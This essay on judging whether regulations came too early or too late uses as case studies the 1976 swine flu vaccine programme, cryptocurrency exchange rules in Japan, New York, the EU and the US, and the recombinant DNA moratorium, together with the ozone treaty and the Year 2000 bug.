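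Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes why officials were worried. Major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle. There was also a theory that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. New strains typically appeared in a few people at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

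On 10 March a committee advising the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met. One member, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. He was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people. The committee never properly discussed the idea. According to some accounts, David Sencer, the CDC's director, considered it with a few members during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. He had some reason to think so, since in the 1957 pandemic Americans had received only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before the massive outbreaks.

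Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole population before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. He later said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it".

The programme gave the vaccine to about 40 million people. In December the CDC suspended it because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disorder. By then the agency had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the evidence suggested that the syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation.

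The pandemic never came. The vaccine cannot explain its absence, because most Americans never received it and the virus did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter. Hansen and Tickner, who examined 88 alleged false alarms, count the episode as one of only four genuine ones. The programme was unnecessary, but that does not show it was unreasonable. Suppose officials thought the chance of a pandemic was equally likely to be 20% or 2%. When no pandemic came, the probability that 20% had been the right figure would have fallen only from 50% to 45%.

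Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong given the science of the time. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next health secretary, are more critical. In *Reflections* (1978), the closing chapter of their report, they call all-out action a mistake, and most of their reasons do not depend on the outcome. Nearly every expert had told Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not. Only the order for vaccine was urgent, because manufacturers needed time to grow it in eggs. The decision to inject people could have waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, but Sencer combined the two decisions into one with a two-week deadline.

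Officials also never said what evidence would change their minds. Months passed without new cases, and British researchers who gave the virus to six volunteers saw only minor symptoms in four of them. Ford still had no basis for reconsidering, because his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown.

This criticism is weakest on speed. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months if the virus had reappeared. They said this after the event, when nobody could test it, and the experience of 1957 gives reason to doubt it.

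By a rough calculation, whether it was better to vaccinate at once or store the vaccine depends heavily on how many deaths the delay would have allowed. Neustadt and Fineberg put deaths from the side effect at about one in every two million vaccinated people, so vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have killed about 100. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If storing the vaccine had let a tenth of that many die before people were vaccinated, vaccinating at once would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3%. If the delay had let only one in a hundred of those deaths happen, the chance would have had to be above about 23%. This assumes that a pandemic would have led to universal vaccination under either plan.

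These figures depend on a rate of side effects that nobody knew in March 1976, and they leave out money and trust. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have foreseen the damage to the CDC's reputation, because the most likely outcome was always that no pandemic would occur. A reasonable person could have favoured vaccinating at once, but it is much harder to defend the committee's failure to debate storing the vaccine, which Alexander had proposed at the time.

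### Reducing the bias

Alexander's proposal counts against the committee because it came before the decision. One safeguard is to judge officials using only documents from the time, such as minutes, memoranda and published research. Later interviews are a poor substitute because people misremember their own forecasts, as they did after Nixon's visits.

Documents do not remove the bias, though, because someone who knows the result still chooses which ones to read. A historian who goes looking for early warnings of a known harm will usually find some. A fairer historian would also collect the reassurances and the equally confident warnings of harms that never came, and then ask whether an official could have told them apart. The records may also lack the most useful facts. The minutes of the 1976 meeting contain no real discussion of storing the vaccine. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant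 secretary for health, were proud of refusing to put a number on the risk of a pandemic, so nobody can now check how accurate their estimate was.

A second method is to consider the opposite, by explaining how the same facts could have led to a different result. Wittlin reports that this has reduced hindsight bias in most studies that tried it. The most successful versions made people write the alternatives down or estimate their probability, while Kamin and Rachlinski only asked students to imagine them. Even so, a spoken argument can sometimes help. In a mock trial by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, 29% of people who did not know the outcome called a board's decision negligent, compared with 57% of those who knew it. Among people who knew the outcome but had heard the defence lawyer urge them not to judge with hindsight, 37% did. Asking for too many alternatives can backfire,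 perhaps because people who struggle to think of another one conclude that the result was inevitable.

A critic of the swine flu programme could use this method by describing a winter in which the virus came back and killed thousands while the vaccine sat in a warehouse. If that story is easy to write from what people knew in March 1976, the decision to vaccinate looks less foolish.

The surest way to avoid hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from the people judging. Some American courts do this in part by splitting trials, so that jurors decide who was at fault before they hear about the injuries. In a 1963 study of a federal court in Illinois, defendants won about a third of ordinary trials and more than half of split ones. Researchers could judge a regulation similarly by giving specialists a file of papers from the time, with the names removed. This might work for an obscure chemical,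 but hardly for social media, because the specialists have lived through its history.

Hiding the outcome from evaluators also hides any legitimate evidence it contains. Evaluators could instead write down a verdict based on the file, then learn what happened and explain any change. They would have good reason to change their view of how dangerous the technology was, but not their view of the officials unless the outcome was evidence of what the officials had known.

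## Comparing with what did not happen: cryptocurrency rules in different countries

Every judgment that a rule came early or late depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the rule had come at another time, in another form or not at all. Even a critic who has overcome hindsight bias and judges officials only by what they knew cannot observe what would have happened.

Cryptocurrency is a good test because countries regulated the same technology, and sometimes the same firm, at different dates. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is digital money. A network of computers, rather than a bank, records who owns it. Anyone who knows a coin's secret code, or private key, can spend the coin. Many people leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades for its customers and holds their keys. If thieves break in or managers misuse the coins, customers may lose everything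 they left there.

### Four alternatives to the actual rule

A critic can compare a rule with four alternatives. The examples here concern Japan's law on cryptocurrency exchanges, which took effect in 2017.

| Alternative | Complaint it tests | Question about Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The rule was useless or harmful | Would customers of a failing exchange have lost more without the law? |
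| The same rule earlier | The rule came too late | Would a law in 2012 have saved the customers of Mt. Gox, which collapsed in 2014? |
| The same rule later | The rule came too early | Would Japan have gained more firms, and suffered no more thefts, by waiting until 2020? |
| A different rule | The rule had the wrong content | Would a limit on online storage have reduced the Coincheck theft of 2018? |

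Evidence that compares a law with one alternative may not help compare it with another. If customers did better under Japan's law than they would have without it, the law was worth having, but Japan might still have done better to pass it earlier or later. Likewise, the evidence against the steamboat act of 1838 supported a different rule, not an earlier one.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

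Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or look for real cases that resemble it but lack the cause. Nobody can observe the imagined case, and the real cases may differ from the original in other ways that matter.

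Without rules for comparing what happened with what might have happened, critics can invent whichever past suits them. Tetlock and Belkin (2020) proposed criteria for such comparisons in a book first published in 1996, and Levy (2015) revised and extended them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

One criterion is to change as little of the real past as possible. Imagining that Al Gore won the American election of 2000 requires changing only a few ballots in Florida, while imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 requires changing far more, and whatever had made it democratic would have changed much else. Fearon borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term cotenability for the underlying requirement that the imagined change be able to coexist with the other facts in the argument. The economic historian Robert Fogel broke this rule when he estimated how the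 American economy would have grown without railways. He supposed that cars would have developed in their place, but the social theorist Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways.

Fearon expects specific policy decisions to pass this test more easily than large causes such as nationalism. Moving the vote on a law six months earlier may alter almost nothing else, but moving it ten years earlier may require a different legislature, better-informed officials and an industry that did not yet exist.

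Another criterion is that the alternative must have been available at the time. The historian Niall Ferguson would admit only alternatives that people demonstrably considered. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 qualifies, since a committee member proposed it. Another historian, Paul Schroeder, would add options that people failed to see. Levy accepts an overlooked option if leaders missed it by accident, but not if they passed it over because they thought it too expensive or politically dangerous. Such strictness suits a critic who wants to assign blame, but one who only wants to know what harm a delay did can reasonably consider laws that no politician would have supported.

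The critic should also trace each step from the imagined change to the imagined result, using causal links that hold in real cases. Each added step makes the result less likely. If a result needs six steps and each has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a 53% chance. A different event may also lead to the original outcome. Historians often cite the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of escalation in Vietnam, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", because another would soon come along. Similarly, if one exchange had not collapsed, another might have done so a year later and prompted the same law.

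Political loyalties influence these judgements. In the early 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that conservatives thought it probably would have and liberals thought it probably would not. The answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been part of a test for it. Both sides agreed that Reagan could easily have died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but disagreed about what would have followed.

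### Comparing places and dates of adoption

Comparing real countries replaces some of this imagination with data. Suppose thefts from exchanges cost customers 50 a year in country A and 40 in country B. A then adopts a rule and B does not, and losses fall to 30 in A and 35 in B. The estimated effect of the rule is 15, which is the fall of 20 in A minus the fall of 5 in B. This assumes that A's losses would also have fallen by 5 without the rule. That assumption is itself a counterfactual, and Fearon shows that statistical comparisons of real cases generally rest on one like it.

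If many places adopt the same rule in different years, researchers can compare those that have adopted it with those that have not yet done so. This is the most direct evidence about timing, because the date is the main thing that varies. Using early adopters as the comparison for late ones can give wrong results. Suppose a rule reduces an early adopter's losses by a further 5 units every year as its inspectors gain experience. If the rule has no effect in the late adopter's first year, the comparison will wrongly suggest that the rule raised the late adopter's losses by 5 units.

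Comparisons also mislead when countries regulate because they expect harm. A country with many exchanges, or one that has just suffered a large theft, has more reason to pass a strict law. Countries with strict laws might therefore have large losses, even if every law reduced them.

Firms can also move between the places being compared. Suppose two states have 100 firms each, and a rule in one drives ten firms to the other. The first now has 90 and the second 110, a gap of 20, although the first lost only ten and no firm closed. If the firms that moved were the most careless, the rule will also seem to have made firms safer when it only moved the danger to the other state.

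Firms may also act before a rule begins. In the example above, if A's exchanges had improved their security in the year before the rule, A's losses might already have fallen to 40. The further fall to 30 would then give an estimated effect of 5 instead of 15.

Statistics can't fully make up for a lack of similar cases. *Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* proves that the further a question lies from the data, the more its answer can depend on the researcher's choice of model. In 2012, no country had a law like the one Japan later adopted, so any estimate of what such a law would have done then depends mostly on assumptions.

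### Japan's rules and the exchanges that failed before them

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company, once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. It halted withdrawals in February 2014 and filed for bankruptcy, reporting about 850,000 bitcoins missing, of which it later found 200,000. *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan* (Amaya, 2022), a presentation by a vice minister at Japan's Financial Services Agency, puts the loss at $480 million. Creditors received no bitcoin until 2024. According to *Mt. Gox Repayment Timeline* (Nygaard, 2026), the trustee paid out about three-quarters of the remaining bitcoin within a year and then almost stopped. *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that more than 19,500 creditors had received coins by March 2025.

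Japan's parliament passed its first law on cryptocurrency exchanges in 2016, and it took effect in April 2017. Exchanges had to register, check customers' identities, hold a minimum amount of capital, manage their systems securely and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Amaya attributes the law mainly to the collapse of Mt. Gox and to international pressure, especially guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. In June 2015 the task force told countries to register or license exchanges. Japan would therefore probably have regulated exchanges within a few years even if Mt. Gox had survived.

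In January 2018 thieves took $530 million of customers' coins from another Tokyo exchange, Coincheck. The company had applied for registration, and the law let it keep trading while it waited for a decision. It had kept the stolen coins in a "hot" wallet, whose keys are stored on a system connected to the internet. Coincheck repaid its customers from its own funds.

Japan's parliament tightened the law in 2019, with effect from May 2020. Morrison & Foerster's *Japanese Cryptocurrency Update* (2020) and the Cabinet Office's order on exchanges (2017), as later amended, set out the details. An exchange must place customers' cash in a trust with the customers as beneficiaries. Every business day it must calculate what it owes them, and it must make up any shortfall within two business days. If the exchange goes bankrupt, a lawyer, accountant or similar professional acts for the customers.

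An exchange must keep at least 95% of customers' coins, by value, in cold wallets, which hold the keys on devices that have never been connected to the internet, or in storage with equally strong technical protection. It may keep up to 5% in hot wallets for daily trading, but it must set aside the same quantity of its own coins in separate cold wallets. Customers have a claim on those coins ahead of other creditors. An outside accountant must audit these arrangements at least once a year.

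The verdict on this history depends on which of the four alternatives it is compared with. A different rule in 2017 is the easiest alternative to defend. Offline storage was already common, so officials could have capped hot-wallet holdings in the first law without changing much else. If Coincheck had obeyed a 5% cap, the thieves could have reached only a small fraction of what they took, and the company's own reserve could have covered the loss. The weakest assumption is that Coincheck would have obeyed, since it was not yet a registered exchange.

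The claim that an earlier law would have saved the Mt. Gox customers is much harder to support. Investigators later concluded that thieves had begun draining the exchange in 2011 and had taken most of the missing coins by the middle of 2013. An audit in 2012 might have exposed the theft in time, and a publicly known break-in at Mt. Gox in June 2011 had given Japan some warning. But in mid-2012 all the bitcoin in the world was worth less than $100 million. Hardly any legislature would have written a detailed law for so small a market, and the regulator would have needed staff who could check a bitcoin wallet. A law in late 2013, after the price had soared, is more plausible. It would have come too late to save the stolen coins, although an audit might have stopped new customers from depositing money.

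Japan's law plainly came after the first harm, but it is much less clear that officials missed a realistic chance to prevent the loss.

### The FTX collapse in Japan and elsewhere

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits, and the money was missing when customers rushed to withdraw it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. According to Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023), the collapse left more than a million creditors stranded.

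FTX's Japanese subsidiary had also stopped withdrawals. According to The Block's *FTX Japan ordered by country's financial regulator to suspend operations*, Japan's regulators suspended its business and ordered it to keep assets in Japan equal to its liabilities, so that the money would not go to foreign affiliates. The company reported in its *Notice on Administrative Action* (2023) that it had kept customers' cash in trust and their coins in cold wallets, as the law required.

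Withdrawals reopened on 21 February 2023, 101 days after the bankruptcy filing, and FTX Japan (2024) states that customers could withdraw their balances one for one. Customers of the main exchange received the first general payments two years later, in February 2025. These payments went to people with claims of up to $50,000, who received about 119% of their accounts' November 2022 value.

The Japanese customer with one bitcoin could withdraw the coin itself, then worth about $24,000, and benefit if its price rose. The bankruptcy valued the other customer's bitcoin at about $16,900, and that customer received about $20,000 in early 2025, when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. Part of this gap is luck, because the price might have fallen. But the Japanese customer would have regained access two years sooner and been free to sell or keep the coin whatever the price did.

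Both groups of customers were exposed to the same parent company's failure, on the same day and for the same reason, so this comparison excludes many of the differences that make countries hard to compare. Some differences remain. The Japanese unit was solvent, with ¥19.6 billion in cash and deposits and more than 100,000 customers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *FTX Japan poised for sale as bankruptcy process begins* (2022). It was also new to the group. The Paypers' *FTX Japan resumes customer withdrawals* notes that FTX had bought Liquid Japan, a licensed exchange, only in April 2022, so Bankman-Fried may not have had time to drain its funds.

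But the law may also explain why FTX Japan was solvent. A company that must keep 95% of its customers' coins offline, put their cash in trust and submit to audits has little of their money to lend to an affiliate. Comparing FTX Japan only with other solvent parts of the group would therefore leave out part of the law's effect. FTX's European unit and LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange under federal supervision, were solvent too. This suggests that supervision protected customers, although FTX may also have bought firms that were already sound.

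Steps other than segregation also mattered. The Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions Against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022) lists the company as both a cryptocurrency exchange and a securities business, and the order to keep assets in Japan came under securities law. Until Japan amended its payments law in 2025, regulators could not give such an order to an exchange that offered only ordinary trading. The American bankruptcy also conflicted with Japanese law. A commenter in *Block11 Lessons from FTX Collapse and New Capital Risk Framework*, an online discussion, complains that the American court took jurisdiction over the funds without the consent of those who controlled them in Japan. Customers got their money back partly because FTX's American lawyers accepted that it did not belong to the bankrupt group.

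Japan's rule does not stop every theft. In May 2024 thieves took bitcoin worth about ¥48 billion from DMM Bitcoin, a registered exchange. Its corporate group covered customers' losses, and the exchange later closed. The rule seems more effective at preserving customers' claims when a firm fails than at preventing theft.

All this is fairly strong evidence that the rule was better than no rule for FTX's Japanese customers, but weak evidence that Japan was right to act as early as 2017, because it could have adopted the rules in 2021 and still protected the same people. Showing the value of acting in 2017 would require evidence of losses avoided in the years between. The best-known event of those years is the Coincheck theft, which the first law did not prevent.

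### New York's BitLicense and the firms that left

Critics of early licensing usually cite New York. The state's financial regulator proposed a licence for cryptocurrency businesses, the BitLicense, in July 2014 and adopted it in June 2015. Firms had until August to apply or stop serving New Yorkers. An application cost $5,000, and applicants had to pay lawyers and set up systems to identify customers, keep records and protect against hackers.

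About ten firms announced that they would leave New York, among them the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex. ShapeShift, which let people swap coins without opening an account, objected to collecting personal information. The regulator had issued only four BitLicenses by the end of 2017. The link between the rule and the departures is direct and well documented, since the firms named the licence as their reason for leaving.

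These departures show that the rule had an effect, but not that it came too early. Most of the firms closed their New York accounts without moving an office and kept serving customers elsewhere, so the loss fell mainly on New Yorkers, who had fewer exchanges to choose from. The announcements came from companies that wanted the rule changed, and they can't be used to count the firms that never opened in the state.

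New York's later change suggests that the problem was the rule's content rather than its timing. In 2020 the regulator introduced a conditional licence that let a new firm operate in partnership with one already approved, and PayPal used it that year to enter the market. If the problem was the cost of entry, New York could have offered the conditional licence in 2015 without changing the date of the rule.

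New Yorkers were lucky to avoid some of the firms that stayed out. FTX's American exchange had no licence in the state and did not serve its residents, so they escaped a bankruptcy that trapped customers in other states. State supervision did not always protect customers, however. Gemini, an exchange with a New York trust charter, offered accounts that earned interest by lending customers' coins to another company. That company froze withdrawals days after FTX failed, and customers waited about 18 months to recover their coins.

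Broader evidence that regulation drives business away is thin. In a 2021 study, the legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach compared trading on exchanges around the world before and after regulatory announcements, including new licensing schemes, and found almost no effect. This is evidence against businesses leaving in large numbers, but trading volume does not measure how many firms people chose not to start, and exchanges in those years often inflated the volumes they reported.

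Japan's numbers are just as inconclusive. Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain 2023* (2023) counts 30 licensed exchanges in March 2023 and suggests that Japan's head start in regulation may have helped the industry. The firm's *Blockchain 2025* (2025) counts 29 a year later, and *Japan's crypto-asset, stablecoin and security token regulations* (Ochiai, Tanizaki and Matsuda, 2025) reports 32 in April 2025. Licensing did not drive every exchange out of Japan, but the count might have been twice as high without it. Kraken and the American exchange Coinbase both left Japan in early 2023, blaming market conditions.

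### The newer rules in Europe, the United States and Japan

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) allows a closer test of what the same rule would have done if it had arrived earlier. The European Commission proposed it in September 2020, and negotiators reached a deal in June 2022, five months before FTX failed. MiCA has applied to exchanges since 30 December 2024, and a transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Exchanges must keep customers' coins separate from their own, and firms that hold coins for customers are liable for losses they cause. MiCA does not require firms to keep a fixed share of coins offline.

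A critic can imagine MiCA in force by November 2022 without changing much history, because its text already existed. It is harder to say whether MiCA would have helped Europeans who used FTX. It lets customers approach a foreign exchange on their own initiative, so some would still have sent money to the Bahamas.

Firms' movements and early reactions can also complicate an evaluation, as they do with MiCA. A licence from one member state is valid in all of them, which gives firms a reason to apply where approval is easiest. In July 2025 the EU's markets authority criticised parts of Malta's licensing process, and two months later the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for central supervision. By then Coinbase had already removed stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise a fixed value, usually one dollar) that did not comply with MiCA from its European exchange. The Commission's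 full report on how MiCA has worked is due by the end of June 2027, so there is no thorough official assessment yet.

Japan is revising its rules again. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the government submitted a bill in April 2026 to bring cryptocurrency under its main securities law. Baker McKenzie's *Japan moves to enhance transparency in crypto asset markets* reports that exchanges are expected to face requirements equivalent to those for securities firms, and would still have to segregate customer assets and use cold wallets. Japan's early start did not lock it into its first law, which weakens the argument that acting early means living with early mistakes.

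The United States passed its first major federal cryptocurrency law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It covers stablecoins and requires issuers to back each dollar of coins with a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt. If an issuer fails, coin holders have priority over other creditors. Judged by the first harm, Congress was late, because TerraUSD, a stablecoin without such backing, had collapsed three years earlier, wiping out about $40 billion, including losses on a linked coin. But the act contains little about how exchanges should store customers' coins, so passing it in 2021 would not have stopped the misuse of deposits at FTX.

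The GENIUS Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, but issuers have already responded. In September 2025 Tether, the largest, announced a separate coin for the American market, designed to comply with the act. A researcher who compares stablecoins just before and just after January 2027 will miss such changes, so the comparison should start from a date before Congress took up the bill.

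## When the feared harm never comes: recombinant DNA

Countries regulated cryptocurrency at different times, which made it possible to compare their rules. Recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, allows almost no such comparison. In 1974 biologists around the world stopped the same experiments at the same time, and they later resumed work under similar rules. The epidemics and cancers they feared never came, and people still disagree about whether the rules prevented them or the danger never existed.

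### From one experiment to national rules

Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying whether a monkey virus called SV40 could carry genes into animal cells. Berg and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, also planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Robert Pollack was an instructor. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall Pollack's concern that the experiment might cause cancer in humans. Pollack telephoned Berg, who consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* experiment that autumn.

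Splicing DNA was slow and difficult until 1972, when researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, which join easily to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described the method at a conference in June 1973. The participants wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a study of the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

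In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange) or other viruses. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but scientists observed it.

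About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a quarrelsome meeting. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict new rules. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that courts might hold them liable for accidents. The next morning the meeting agreed that most work could resume with safeguards matched to its risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

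A new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that the committee's first full draft was weaker than the Asilomar statement. Forty-eight biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them.

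Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, wanted guidelines instead of a law because the NIH could revise them more easily. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979 but passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Looser guidelines took effect in January 1979, and by about 1982 the NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to committees at each institution.

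In 2019 the NIH ended three national mechanisms for guidance, monitoring and review, which by then mainly concerned gene therapy. In *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, Cargill (2026) argues that ending them weakened oversight of newer techniques such as transplanting animal organs into people.

### Physical and biological containment

Physical containment uses equipment, rooms and working habits to keep an organism inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses organisms weakened so that they should die if they escape. The Asilomar statement combined the two.

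| Level | Example of an experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | None |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Safer organisms as they become available |
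| Moderate | Inserting DNA from primates | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Weakened organisms only |
| High | Some work with highly dangerous microbes | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Rigorously tested organisms that grow only in the laboratory |

The NIH turned the physical levels into four laboratory grades, P1 to P4, and ranked the biological barriers from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory. Researchers could partly trade one kind of protection for the other. For example, an experiment with unsorted primate DNA could be done in a P3 laboratory with an EK3 organism or in a P4 laboratory with an EK2 organism.

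Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted biological containment at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then built the best-known weakened strain of *E. coli*, χ1776. It could not make a chemical its cell wall needed, so researchers had to supply the chemical in its food.

### The preparedness paradox

Recombinant DNA is a clear case of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary in hindsight. No epidemic followed the precautions of 1976, but that alone cannot show whether the precautions worked or the danger was imaginary.

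One way to test whether a feared harm is real is to create the feared situation under tight control. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH did this with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. They put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. No mouse became infected. Mice did become infected when the researchers used an enzyme to cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid carrying it and injected that DNA, so the test could have detected a danger. In related tests, some forms of the spliced DNA infected mice directly, but much less readily than the virus itself.

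This is good evidence about one virus in one kind of bacterium, but other microbes might have behaved differently. A 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, offered broader reassurance, concluding that scientists were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, into an epidemic germ by accident. Biologists also discovered that year that many animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that receives such a gene directly from an animal usually cannot make a working protein from it.

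Relaxing a precaution gives another kind of evidence about the danger. The lack of accidents under the strict rules of 1976 to 1978 was only weak evidence that the work was safe. After 1979 scientists did far more work with far less protection, and in 2004 Berg wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. As in the earlier probability example, years without accidents are stronger evidence of safety when there is less protection. They still do not prove that every experiment was safe, because the NIH first loosened the rules on the work that looked safest.

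The absence of harm is also better evidence that the risk was low if a precaution worked badly. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Katja Grace that the makers of weakened bacteria had usually removed a gene needed to make a nutrient. Ordinary *E. coli* in the gut and in sewers still make that nutrient and can feed it to the weakened strain when they break open. Church's group tested this and found that the weakened bacteria survived.

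An early test had missed the problem because it used germ-free rats and mice. Researchers chose them because animals without other microbes should be the easiest to colonise, and every attempt with χ1776 failed. But those animals also had no living gut bacteria to feed the strain. If weakened bacteria did sometimes survive outside laboratories, the lack of any resulting disease is better evidence that they were harmless than it would be if they had always died there.

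All this strongly suggests that ordinary gene splicing in *E. coli* was never very dangerous, but it does not show that every use of the technique is safe. Church also described how Australian researchers added a gene to mousepox, expecting to make the virus milder, and made it deadlier instead. The Soviet Union deliberately used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons.

### The ozone layer and the Year 2000 bug

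The evidence of harm avoided is much stronger for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, the world lost about two-thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled during northern summers in the middle latitudes.

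Nobody can observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, but researchers can test the models that simulate it. Chemists had measured the relevant reactions in laboratories, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, before the treaty. The models reproduce the ozone losses of the 1980s and 1990s and the slow recovery that began after CFC levels started to fall. Recombinant DNA caused no partial harm that anyone could have used to check a forecast.

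Even this estimate compares the treaty only with having no limits. Without a treaty in 1987, governments would probably have acted once the damage got worse, so the harm avoided by acting in 1987 instead of 1997 is smaller than the model's total. Judging the timing would require running the model with a late treaty.

The Year 2000 bug allows a comparison between countries. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. American businesses and public bodies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong in Italy, Russia or South Korea either, though by most accounts they had prepared much less. The economist John Quiggin therefore argued that much of the spending was unnecessary.

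The comparison is weaker than it looks because some countries benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Firms in Italy and South Korea used American software that its makers had already repaired, and late starters could copy solutions that others had paid for. Russia also depended less on computers. But the problem was real. In 2000, an uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The evidence best supports the view that repairs to critical systems were worthwhile but many others could have waited until something failed.

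### Four tests of success

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asks separate questions about the danger, the concern, the actions and their likely effect on a real threat, rather than giving a single verdict. Grace wrote the evaluation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted lessons for AI safety. MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted the evaluation's conclusions.

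Grace concludes that the accidental dangers discussed in 1975 were close to nonexistent. Most of the scientists never said that disaster was likely, so this does not make their forecasts bad. Berg recalled that committee members privately thought there was little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero. Grace judges that people who thought this way made fairly good forecasts, although people who put the risk even lower did better.

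It is harder to say whether the concern was reasonable. Berg later admitted overestimating the risks but added that "we had no data as a basis for deciding", while Watson came to regard the episode as a mistake. Grace tentatively sides with the majority of scientists at the time, who thought the concern justified action. Fredrickson goes further, saying that a fair judge must ignore both the later absence of harm and the later benefits of the research. That is the right rule for judging the scientists, but deciding whether the danger existed requires looking at what happened later.

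Evidence from the time is mixed. At a meeting in 1973, scientists learned that several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no sign of change in cancer rates. At Asilomar, two British researchers presented experiments suggesting that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar meeting moved too fast to consider such evidence properly.

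On the other hand, there were good reasons to expect leaks. Many of the new gene splicers were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and laboratories commonly moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube plugged with cotton. In 1973 smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. The scientists were right that something might get out, but they overestimated the harm it would do.

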